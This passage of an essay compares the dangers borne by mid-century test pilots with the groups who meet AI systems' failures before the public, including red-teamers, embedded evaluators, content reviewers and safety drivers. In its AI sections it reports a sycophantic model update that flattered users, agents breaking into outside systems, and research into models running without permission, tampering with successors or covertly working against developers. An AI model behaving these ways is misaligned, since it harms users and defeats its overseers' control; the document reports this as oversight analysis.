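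Secrecy protected officials from having to defend the losses. On 13 June 1950 an MP, Major Beamish, asked how many jet fighters had crashed beyond repair since the victory over Japan, and how many pilots had been killed or injured. Arthur Henderson, the Secretary of State for Air, replied that jets had no more accidents than comparable piston-engined aircraft, but that it would be "contrary to public policy to publish statistics in this field" (Hansard, 1950).

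Henderson may have been right about British accident rates, but nobody outside the Air Ministry could check. American insurers soon found that jet fighter pilots died about 60 percent more often than pilots of propeller fighters. This does not prove him wrong, because the figure covers American deaths rather than British accidents. Still, a minister with reassuring figures had an obvious reason to publish them. Defenders of the secrecy usually argue that an enemy could use such figures to estimate the strength of the fighter force. That is a fair reason to withhold the number of aircraft written off, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of pilots injured.

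In the same month, George Strauss gave Parliament a year-by-year count of deaths in the Ministry of Supply's aircraft tests. The government was therefore more open about the few people who died testing aircraft than about the many who died flying them in squadrons. Strauss was less open about the aircraft themselves. When an MP asked him in June 1948 to obtain details of the X-1 from the Americans, he replied that it was "not in the public interest to answer", according to Hansard (1948). The Americans had been no more open about Yeager's supersonic flight.

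Secrecy therefore helped hide the scale of the squadron losses, but it can't have been the main reason the public tolerated test pilots' deaths. Newspapers reported the most famous of those deaths within a day or so, and the tests continued.

### The Miles M.52

The M.52 shows that a government could decide differently. In 1943 Britain asked Miles, a maker of light aircraft, for a jet that could fly at 1,000 miles an hour at 36,000 feet. Miles designed a bullet-shaped fuselage with very thin, straight wings and a horizontal tail that moved as a whole, the feature that later let Yeager keep control of the X-1. The government cancelled the project in February 1946, when the detailed design was about 90 percent complete.

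Officials gave several reasons over the next nine years. The Chronicle (Levin)'s *Flying at Tremendous Speeds* (1946) reports that when Miles made the story public in September 1946, the Ministry of Supply replied only that it was exploring "other avenues" of research. It also reports that Ben Lockspeiser objected to asking pilots to fly such aircraft before scientists knew exactly what happened at supersonic speeds. In October, the Evening Star's *Supersonic Speeds* (1946) repeated that Britain was using robot aircraft because the experiments were too dangerous for people. But Gatland's *Rocket Propulsion* (1947) reports that the official reason was "economy", which Gatland doubts.

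The most detailed explanation is in the Royal Aircraft Establishment's *Flight Trials of a Rocket-propelled Transonic Research Model* (1954), which its staff wrote in 1950. They list three problems:

- The M.52 was unlikely to reach the speed of sound.
- Wind-tunnel tests of a model showed that it would lose much of its stability in pitch at high subsonic speeds, as all existing aircraft did.
- The pilot could not escape safely at high speed.

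The White Paper of 1955 gives danger as the only reason. It states that so little was known in 1946 that the risks of piloted supersonic flight were "unacceptably great".

Concern for pilots became more prominent as a reason nine years after the cancellation, which deserves some suspicion because it sounds better than saving money. The Engineer's *September 1946* attributes the cancellation to budget constraints, and Miles said afterwards that Lockspeiser had told him the same. The new Labour government was also cutting defence spending. But the White Paper openly says that the government cancelled other research aircraft to save money after the devaluation of 1949. If money had been the whole reason in 1946, the government could have said so there too.

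The concern about escape also predated the cancellation. *On the aerodynamics of the Miles M.52 (E.24/43)* (Brinkworth, 2010) cites a Royal Aircraft Establishment report from November 1945 on wind-tunnel tests of the pilot's emergency escape. According to Gatland, explosive charges would cut the cabin's supports and blow it clear of the aircraft, a large parachute would slow it down, and the pilot would then climb out and use his own parachute. Mel Apt started nearly the same sequence in the X-2 ten years later and died before he could finish it, so the engineers who called safe escape impossible had a good case.

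But the government did not apply the same standard to other aircraft. According to Scott, it had ordered the DH 108 in October 1945, four months before it cancelled the M.52, and the DH 108's pilots at first had no better means of escape. Officials could have justified the difference by saying that the DH 108 was meant to study swept wings below the speed of sound, but de Havilland died flying one within that range, at about Mach 0.88.

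Another explanation from Scott is that captured German research had convinced officials that a supersonic aircraft needed swept wings and that a straight-winged one might kill its pilot. They were wrong about the wings, as the straight-winged X-1 soon showed by flying faster than sound. Officials probably doubted the M.52 would work, disliked its cost, and worried about its pilot, and each concern strengthened the others. For example, it was harder to justify risking a pilot's life in an aircraft they thought would probably not reach Mach 1.

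### What the cancellation cost

Historians still disagree about whether the M.52 would have succeeded. Miles and the Royal Aircraft Establishment predicted conflicting speeds for it because they estimated fuselage drag differently. Brinkworth rechecked the calculations and concluded that the M.52 could have supplied vital data near and just above the speed of sound when nothing else could, though its engine needed more work to reach full performance. Key.Aero's *M52 versus X-1* cites later research that casts serious doubt on whether the M.52 was ever a rival to the X-1. These views are compatible, since a slower M.52 could still have taught engineers a lot about the transonic range.

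Britain instead used a pilotless model of the M.52, three-tenths the size, which a Mosquito bomber carried to about 36,000 feet and released off the Scilly Isles. In April 1947, Lockspeiser was sure that the model would work and said the only question was how many attempts it would take, according to the Gisborne Herald's *Robot Rocket Plane* (1947). The great advantage of a model was that each failed attempt lost a machine and some months of work but didn't kill a pilot.

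The attempts went badly. The Royal Aircraft Establishment had planned a simple vehicle that would take weeks to build. But the available solid-fuel rockets were too weak, so the engineers switched to liquid fuel, which made the flight longer. The model then needed an autopilot to keep it on course and a radio to send back its measurements. It became a complicated miniature aeroplane that took months to build.

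The Mosquito carrying the first model flew into a storm cloud at 22,000 feet and went out of control. By the time the crew regained control, at about 8,000 feet, the model had fallen into the Bristol Channel. The second model rolled onto its back when the Mosquito released it on 8 October 1947. Its rocket failed to light, and the model blew up. Yeager flew faster than sound six days later. The third model reached Mach 1.38 in October 1948, and its drag agreed reasonably well with wind-tunnel predictions. The establishment's staff concluded that the method was extremely difficult and that its results did not justify the effort.

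A piloted M.52 might have avoided these problems, since it had a jet engine and no autopilot. The models also endangered people. Besides the Mosquito crew's 14,000-foot fall, ground staff once had to replace parts in the second model's fuel lines while it was fully loaded with hydrogen peroxide and alcohol, an operation described as hazardous.

The White Paper concedes that the decision held back British research. Roland Beamont's estimate of a six-year delay roughly matches the gap between Derry's dive in 1948 and the first flight of the supersonic P1A in 1954. But cancelling the M.52 was one of several causes of the delay. Britain also cancelled other research aircraft in 1949, and it was short of wind tunnels because steel was scarce and other building projects came first.

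Cancelling the M.52 may have saved the life of Eric Brown, who was due to make its first flight, but three men died flying the DH 108. Because Britain refused one dangerous aircraft and flew another, it had much of the delay that comes with caution without becoming much safer.

### From crashes to checklists

Solski sums up the testing philosophy of the 1950s as "fly, crash, fix, fly". Engineers waited for an accident, corrected the fault that had caused it, and flew again to see whether the correction worked. Squadrons learned from accidents in a similar way. A speaker at the Royal Air Force Historical Society's seminar said that a new aircraft arrived with one page of orders, and whenever somebody damaged one, an inquiry added another page. The book amounted to "Don't do what the last chap did!" and was three inches thick after 30 years.

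This method does work, after a fashion, because each fault is usually fixed once it has shown itself. The trouble is that somebody has to meet every fault first. What replaced it is called system safety, and it took shape in the late 1950s and 1960s. Engineers go through a design while it is still on paper, ask what would happen if each part failed, and decide which parts need a backup. For the flight tests themselves, Solski describes these steps:

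1. The team lists what could go wrong and how bad each outcome would be, from minor damage to a death.
2. It estimates how likely each one is, for example one in a thousand or one in a million.
3. It combines the two into a rating. A likely and severe hazard makes the test high risk, while a severe but extremely unlikely one may leave it low risk.
4. It changes the test to make the hazard less likely or less harmful.
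5. A safety review board examines the plan, and the head of the test organisation decides whether to approve it.

The fourth step can achieve a great deal because precautions multiply. Suppose that a stall test has a 1 in 50 chance of ending in a spin that the pilot can't stop with the controls. An anti-spin parachute on the tail stops nine such spins out of ten, which leaves a 1 in 500 chance of losing the aircraft. If the pilot can then escape four times out of five, his risk of death is

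1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/2,500

The multiplication is valid only if the precautions don't fail for the same reason. A spin that starts near the ground can make both the anti-spin parachute and the pilot's own useless. The DH 108 already had anti-spin parachutes when Genders died in it, and he jumped too low for his own to open. A review board might have helped that flight most by insisting on more height.

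Many of these precautions existed before system safety did. NACA engineers had taken the X-1 towards Mach 1 in small steps, and their simulator had predicted how the X-2 would go out of control. But in 1956 no procedure required anyone to act on that prediction before Apt took off. A board that asked for a list of hazards would have found turning above Mach 2.4 listed first.

A team using system safety can rate only the hazards it thinks of. Bell's staff would not have listed the leather gaskets, because they thought the oily sludge in the tanks was harmless. People can also knowingly approve a high risk. In 1964 Britain wanted to fly its new bomber, the TSR-2, before a general election. Its engine had already failed four times because of a faulty turbine shaft. Smithsonian Magazine's *Cancelled* recounts how managers told Beamont that they could not promise the engines would hold together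 above 97 percent power, but a safe take-off needed full power for two minutes. He agreed to take the risk for one flight and survived. He later admitted the reasons were political.

### Why the methods changed when they did

Solski's explanation is mostly about money. Prototypes became much more expensive in the late 1950s and 1960s, and neither governments nor manufacturers could afford to go on losing them. If a precaution reduces the chance of losing the aircraft from p₀ to p₁, and the aircraft costs C, it is worth spending up to

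(p₀ − p₁) × C

to save the aircraft alone. A precaution that reduces the risk from 5 percent to 3 percent is worth £10,000 on a £500,000 prototype and £1 million on a £50 million one. The pilot is equally dead in either case, but the second budget pays for a simulator and a team of safety engineers.

Rising prices may have done more for test pilots than sympathy did, and the timing fits. Lockspeiser expressed sympathy in 1946, but tests of the DH 108 continued. Solski adds that a bad accident could do political damage to a large programme, and a country with only one new fighter in development can't easily switch to another.

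Technology made the new approach practical. Solski credits work on ballistic missiles and spacecraft for much of the progress in computer simulation. Better instruments also let a team on the ground follow a test closely, which the X-1's six-channel radio link had not allowed. By 2010, according to *Service Before Self* in *Occupational Health & Safety*, Air Force engineers would work out where an aircraft was weakest, attach strain gauges there, and let the pilot go faster only when the readings matched their predictions. Written test plans could run to hundreds of pages.

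Ejection seats spread gradually and unevenly. *First Flying Wing Aircraft* (The Press, December 1946) reported that a new British research aircraft had an ejection seat for the pilot but none for the observer, so the pilot would probably make the first flights alone. In Britain's V-bombers, the Valiant, Vulcan and Victor, the pilots had ejection seats but the men behind them didn't. Engineers developed a suitable seat for the rear crew, and a volunteer tested it successfully in 1960, but the RAF never fitted it and went on accepting the risk to those crews well beyond the 1950s.

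In 1955 a group of test pilots also founded the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, where men from rival companies and services could compare what they had learned. Such sharing was needed, as gas suppliers had known that leather was dangerous near liquid oxygen for at least a year before leather probably killed two men in the X-2. It is hard to say how many accidents the society prevented. In 2010 its president, Gregory Lewis, told outsiders that under the new methods, teams try to imagine what might go wrong and prepare for it.

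The RAF restored its safety office at about the same time. Accidents had increased during the expansion for the Korean War, and the Inspector-General concluded that people would listen to the office only if it had more staff and regained its old standing. The new Directorate of Flight Safety opened on 1 January 1956. But RAF deaths had already dropped from 333 in 1953 to 182 in 1955, so the directorate can't have caused the first and largest part of the fall. The two-seat jet trainers that arrived from 1949, the end of the Korean expansion and the retirement of early jets are more likely causes. The directorate may have helped reduce deaths further, to 46 in 1960.

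### Safer methods or fewer new aircraft

*Service Before Self*, written after David Cooley, a test pilot with 21 years' experience, died in an F-22 near Edwards in March 2009, puts test pilot deaths at about one every two or three years. The figure probably refers to the US Air Force. Nobody seems to publish a death rate for test pilots for 2025 or 2026, so any statement about the present has to rest on this old figure and on Ken Ellis's observation that no British test pilot had died testing aircraft this century.

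Edwards alone lost 13 test pilots between 1950 and Apt's death in 1956, or nearly two a year. The later rate of one death every two or three years is about four-fifths lower, and the drop is larger if that rate covers the whole Air Force rather than just Edwards.

The risk to each pilot must have fallen too. If test pilots had still been dying at the likely rate for the 1940s and 1950s, between 20 and 50 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, one death every two or three years would mean that the Air Force had only 7 to 25 test pilots. It certainly had many more. If it had 200, the rate would be about 2 deaths per 1,000 pilot-years, close to that of American airline pilots in the early 1950s.

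This still doesn't separate safer methods from fewer new aircraft. The number of deaths each year is roughly

dangerous flights × chance of death on each

and both have changed. The US Navy alone had 22 new fighters make their first flights between 1945 and 1959, whereas the United States now takes a decade or two to produce one. A modern test pilot may spend years trying new software or weapons on an aircraft whose handling is well understood, and would be safer than Welch or Apt even with 1950s methods. Then again, the testing of a single new aircraft can take ten years, so the number of test flights has fallen much less than the number of new designs. If dangerous flights fell by half while deaths fell by four-fifths, the risk on each flight fell by three-fifths. Without a count of those flights, that is only an example.

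The RAF's records cover the whole service rather than test pilots, but they give a better idea of what changed:

| Period | Aircraft written off per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1954 | 462 | 290 | 0.63 |
| 1981 to 1990 | 22 | 12 | 0.55 |

Deaths fell by about 96%, almost entirely because the air force lost fewer aircraft. That was partly because the air force had shrunk, but the Royal Air Force Historical Society also reports a steady fall in losses per 10,000 flying hours, so flying itself became safer.

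Crashes seem to have become only slightly more survivable, despite the ejection seat. The real improvement was probably larger, because the early figures include many lightly damaged aircraft that the RAF scrapped after their crews had walked away. RAF crews made more than 700 successful ejections between 1951 and 1996, while about 2,700 people died. If everyone who ejected would otherwise have been killed, the seats prevented about a fifth of the deaths that would have occurred without them. Preventing crashes saved many more lives.

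## Who meets an AI system's failures before the public does

Flight testing became safer when engineers started to look for dangers before anyone took off. AI companies also test their systems before release, and several groups find the faults, or suffer from them, before most of the public can. None of these groups does everything a test pilot did. Most people who test AI models risk very little, while the people who get hurt tend to have little influence over the product. The closest match is the pilots of the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that AI can fly it, but the Air Force has made their tests about as safe as ordinary flying.

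### What the role requires

A group has to meet five conditions to play the test pilot's part:

1. It meets the product's failures before the public does.
2. It meets them under conditions like real use.
3. Its members suffer the harm when something goes wrong.
4. They consent to the danger.
5. They report what they find to someone who can change the product or stop it.

Yeager met all five criteria in the X-1. Other test pilots failed to meet one or another, including officers whom the Army simply assigned to test work. It would therefore be unfair to reject an AI tester because of doubt about whether it meets one of them.

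The third condition is odd to want, because it would be better if nobody were harmed. It is here because the usual account praises test pilots for taking the danger on themselves. It also has a practical use, since a tester who could die has a strong reason to insist on precautions. Without that risk, a tester needs some other source of pressure, such as the freedom to publish.

The best guide to testing in realistic conditions is *The Right Stuff for AI*, an article by O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer. O'Connor wants testers to try AI on realistic tasks and widen the range of conditions step by step, as in envelope expansion. But an AI system can give different answers to the same input, so it may fail in conditions where it has already worked, whereas an aircraft that handled well at Mach 0.8 yesterday will nearly always do so today.

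A small number of test conversations is weak evidence that an AI system is safe, just as a short run of safe flights was weak evidence that the X-1 was safe. Suppose a failure turns up at random in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 20,000 conversations have a 2 percent chance of seeing it, and they would need about 3 million to reach 95 percent. The public might then hold 100 million conversations and meet it about 100 times. Testers can improve their odds by trying to provoke the failure. If they know enough to make it happen once in a thousand attempts, they need only about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

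| Group | Before release | Like real use | Suffers the harm | Consents | Can get the product changed or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company red-teamers | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if managers agree |
| Staff using models internally | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly | Yes, if managers agree |
| Outside evaluators | Increasingly | Partly | No | Yes | Only by persuasion |
| Reviewers of disturbing material | Often | Partly | Yes | Doubtful | Rarely |
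| Early users | No | Yes | Yes | Often not | Indirectly |
| Safety drivers | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but so do other road users | Mostly | They can stop the car |
| X-62A pilots | Yes | Partly | Yes, but the risk is small | Yes | Yes |

### Company red-teamers and other staff

Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail or do harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this work, which attacks particular safeguards, from asking specialists to try a model on tasks from their own field. For the second kind of test, before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave specialists a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The specialists worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice.

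A specialist who gets a dangerous answer in a red-team test is in no danger from it. The harm would come later, if a malicious user got the same answer and acted on it. Red-teamers therefore find faults much as wind-tunnel engineers do, and there seems to be no good reason for them to take a pilot's risks.

Testers work for a company that can fix the product but does not have to listen to them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and encourage their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour slightly off before the release, but users in a small trial had liked it, so the company released it. Mel Apt's superiors made a similar mistake when they sent him up in the X-2 after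 the simulator had shown how it would go out of control.

Other employees meet failures during ordinary work, because companies use their new models internally before releasing them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, studied how likely AI agents were to act against the intentions of the companies using them internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

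There is a good argument that the worst failures will happen at this stage. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), long before its release a model might, for example, run inside the company without permission or tamper with its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

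Staff therefore satisfy the first two conditions better than anyone else, because they use the model for real work and get it first. They risk much less than test pilots did, usually some time or a damaged file. If an agent does something worse, the victim may well be an outsider who never agreed to the experiment.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators can be more independent than staff, but they depend on the company for access, and until recently they also needed its permission to publish. The contract terms that OpenAI released in November 2025 treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work, so OpenAI could block a report. OpenAI said it reviewed the work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that it never made payment depend on the results.

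In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators something close to an employee's access. Anthropic moved first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members equipment and a workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require some redactions.

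Three weeks later, those redactions turned out to be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

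That right makes a big difference, because readers at least know what is missing. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. The rocket aircraft explosions support this argument, because any company that doubted the NACA's explanation could test it by dropping a weight on oily leather. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the danger worse.

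OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
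- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the systems that monitor the models.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training.

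Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme breaks the promise of employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, which supports this conclusion.

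Restricted contact with staff is one of the main limits on assessors. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation can proceed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

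Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need its own records or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. The rule makes casual remarks hard to use as evidence. Investigators of the X-1A explosion learned about the oily sludge in Bell's oxygen tanks from such a remark by a company representative.

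OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment apart from computing costs and facilities. It controls the text of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of a public report | What the evaluator can do about it |
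|---|---|---|
| Evaluators under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms | Anything it does not approve | Nothing in the published terms |
| METR at Anthropic | Confidential details | Disclose the redactions and their importance |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Confidential details and all results on internal-only models | Disclose restrictions that affected its conclusions, and take the full report to a board committee |

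The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for the comparison with test pilots, because evaluators find failures in these models before the public could encounter them. The public may never hear of those failures, but Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Test pilots also reported privately to people who could act, and the Air Force took eight months to officially confirm the X-1's supersonic flight. This kind of secrecy is compatible with the fifth condition, as long as the committee uses its power.

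None of these evaluators appears to have the power to stop a release, which is the company's decision unless a government intervenes. The US government has its own testers, and in May 2026 it signed agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

More outside scrutiny should follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor its models, and an internal team checks those controls. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems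 get fixed.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is not legally binding, and Trump has said the companies should police themselves. The accord looks a lot like the safety review boards that flight testing adopted, but it gives auditors much less power. The head of a test organisation could refuse to approve a dangerous flight, whereas an auditor under the accord assesses the controls and leaves the decision to the company.

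### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Rules about access do little good if employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak believed the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job.

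These statements don't show who is right. A company needs rules about confidential information, and a safety researcher can break them. But the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and this could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the rules forbid will probably avoid saying some things they allow. Robert Champine, who disliked research flying at Edwards, could ask for a transfer and keep his job. But someone who thinks an AI model is unsafe has concerns that go beyond his own work, and may need to raise them with an outsider.

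### Reviewers of disturbing material

Some of the clearest harm in AI development has happened to workers who read or watch violent and sexual material and label it. Companies use the labelled examples to train filters that keep such material out of a chatbot's answers. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had hired workers in Kenya for this through Sama, an outsourcing company. They read descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. One man told the magazine that he had recurring visions after reading a passage about a man abusing a dog in front of a child. The workers said the counselling was inadequate, which Sama disputed.

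Much more evidence exists about people who did similar work for social media. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, and that most of the cases were severe. These moderators were suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, so the figures can't be used to estimate the rate among all moderators, but they do show that the work can cause serious and lasting illness in many people. Meta said it required its contractors to provide counselling.

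AI reviewers may find their work less or more distressing than these moderators do. Text is probably easier than video for most people, but someone who labels material for a filter may see only the worst of it, while a moderator's queue also contains harmless posts.

Content moderators' consent is doubtful. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Meta and Sama in 2022 and alleged that recruiters had not told applicants what the job involved. Even an honest description may not be enough, because few people can predict what months of the work will do to them. Moderators could resign, but that is a poor safeguard for someone with few other ways to earn a living. By contrast, the test pilot Slick Goodlin could negotiate $150,000 for flying the X-1, and even Yeager, on a captain's pay, badly wanted the job.

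These workers fit one part of the popular story about test pilots better than any other group does, because a few people suffer and the public is spared. But they are not really testing a product, since they mostly see material a filter should catch and have little influence over what the company does with the model.

### Early users

A company can also release a product to a few people first and watch what happens. This is the most realistic test, but early users are members of the public, so it only reduces the number of people harmed.

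Releasing a product to a small group first can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day, and the company takes a day to notice it and withdraw the product. A release to a million people would harm ten of them, while a release to 100 million would harm 1,000. The method works less well for faults that take months to appear, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, because by then the company has usually released the product to everyone.

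Early users often don't know that they are part of a test. People who join a waiting list for an unfinished product have some idea, but a company can also give a new version to a random group of existing users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI ran such trials before the GPT-4o update. The results were misleading because people tend to like flattery, so they rated a harmful change as an improvement. Test pilots could recognise some failures more easily, since a pilot could hardly mistake an aircraft pitching up and down at Mach 0.88 for one that handled well.

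### Safety drivers

A safety driver sits in a self-driving car during tests on real roads and can take over at any moment if it makes a mistake. On paper, this is very close to a test pilot's job, because the driver is paid to be there and would be in the car if it crashed.

The best-known death in such a test, however, was a pedestrian's. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not injured. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency about 1.2 seconds before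 the impact, but Uber had designed it to wait a second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

All of this left the driver as the last protection, and she was looking down at her phone. If a car is travelling at speed v, the driver takes time t to react, and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the distance it needs to stop is

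v × t + v² / 2a

The car was doing about 43 miles per hour, or 19 metres per second. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 55 metres to stop, or just under three seconds' warning. An attentive driver would probably have had that much warning, and the investigators concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

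Vasquez was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. After hours in a car that drives itself well, the person behind the wheel comes to believe there is nothing to watch for. The board blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about this complacency. Some months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The tester was punished in court, but the failure killed Herzberg, who had not agreed to take part in the test.

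Test pilots at Muroc flew over miles of empty desert. A self-driving car has to deal with pedestrians, so its developers must eventually test it near them, and those pedestrians share the risk with the safety driver. Developers can reduce that risk by starting in simulators and on closed tracks. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the speed low and left the factory-fitted automatic braking enabled.

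Safety drivers have since become less common on established routes. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody behind the wheel, and used trained drivers mainly to prepare for new areas. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. Without a safety driver, passengers and other road users face any remaining failures.

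### The pilots of the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards has used for more than two decades to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fitted it with computers that could run AI. By September 2023 it was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Its safety pilots are therefore literally test pilots for an AI system, working at the base where Apt died.

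Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, explained the precautions to The Air Current, an aviation news service. A system dating from the 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft nears one, a "safety trip" disconnects the AI, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The engineers did not change this system when they installed the AI. Gray called the trips disconcerting, because for a moment things still seem to be going wrong, but said that they protect the aircraft very well. He rated all the tests "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16.

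These pilots are the first to encounter the AI's failures. They volunteer for a job they understand, and they report to engineers who can change the software. They would also be on board if the aircraft crashed. Their tests are slightly artificial because they never reveal what the AI would do beyond the limits. The 200 limits also can't protect the pilots from a fault that none of them covers, though the pilot can still take over.

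The Air Force could write those limits down because engineers have known for decades which speeds, altitudes and loads an F-16 can withstand. O'Connor points out that the possible states of an AI system are far harder to define than those of the most complex aircraft. A company testing a chatbot or a software agent therefore has no comparable list of 200 numbers for deciding when to disconnect the model.

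## Whether AI failures can be kept inside testing

Nobody has such a list for a chatbot, but developers could start to build one the way flight testers built theirs. O'Connor argued for this in December 2023, and in November 2026 the heads of OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole industry. The method works only if a failed test hurts nobody outside the test, the model behaves in testing as it would in real use, and developers can try again after a failure. Events in 2026 have cast doubt on the first two conditions, and some researchers think the third will eventually stop being true.

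### The case for testing AI like an aircraft

O'Connor explains that in envelope expansion, a new aircraft's first flight is often just a take-off, a circuit of the airfield and a landing. What testers learn in the later steps determines the limits for ordinary pilots, who rarely need to fly at the edge of what the aircraft can do.

A developer could do the same with an AI system, for example by first letting it draft text that a person reads before using, and later letting it act with less supervision. O'Connor suggests that software could enforce the limits, or at least warn the operator when the system crosses one. But if a system keeps learning, its limits keep changing, so testers would have to repeat tests it had already passed. O'Connor leaves open whether AI is hard to test by nature, or whether engineers just lack good instruments and decades of experience, as the engineers at Muroc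 did in 1946.

Engineers can repair software much faster than aircraft. The team testing the X-62A changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. By comparison, North American needed nine days to deliver a larger fin for the F-100A, even though it was rushing. The X-62A team also started in safe conditions and moved gradually to riskier ones. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacking ones, and finally head-on passes in which the two fighters came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

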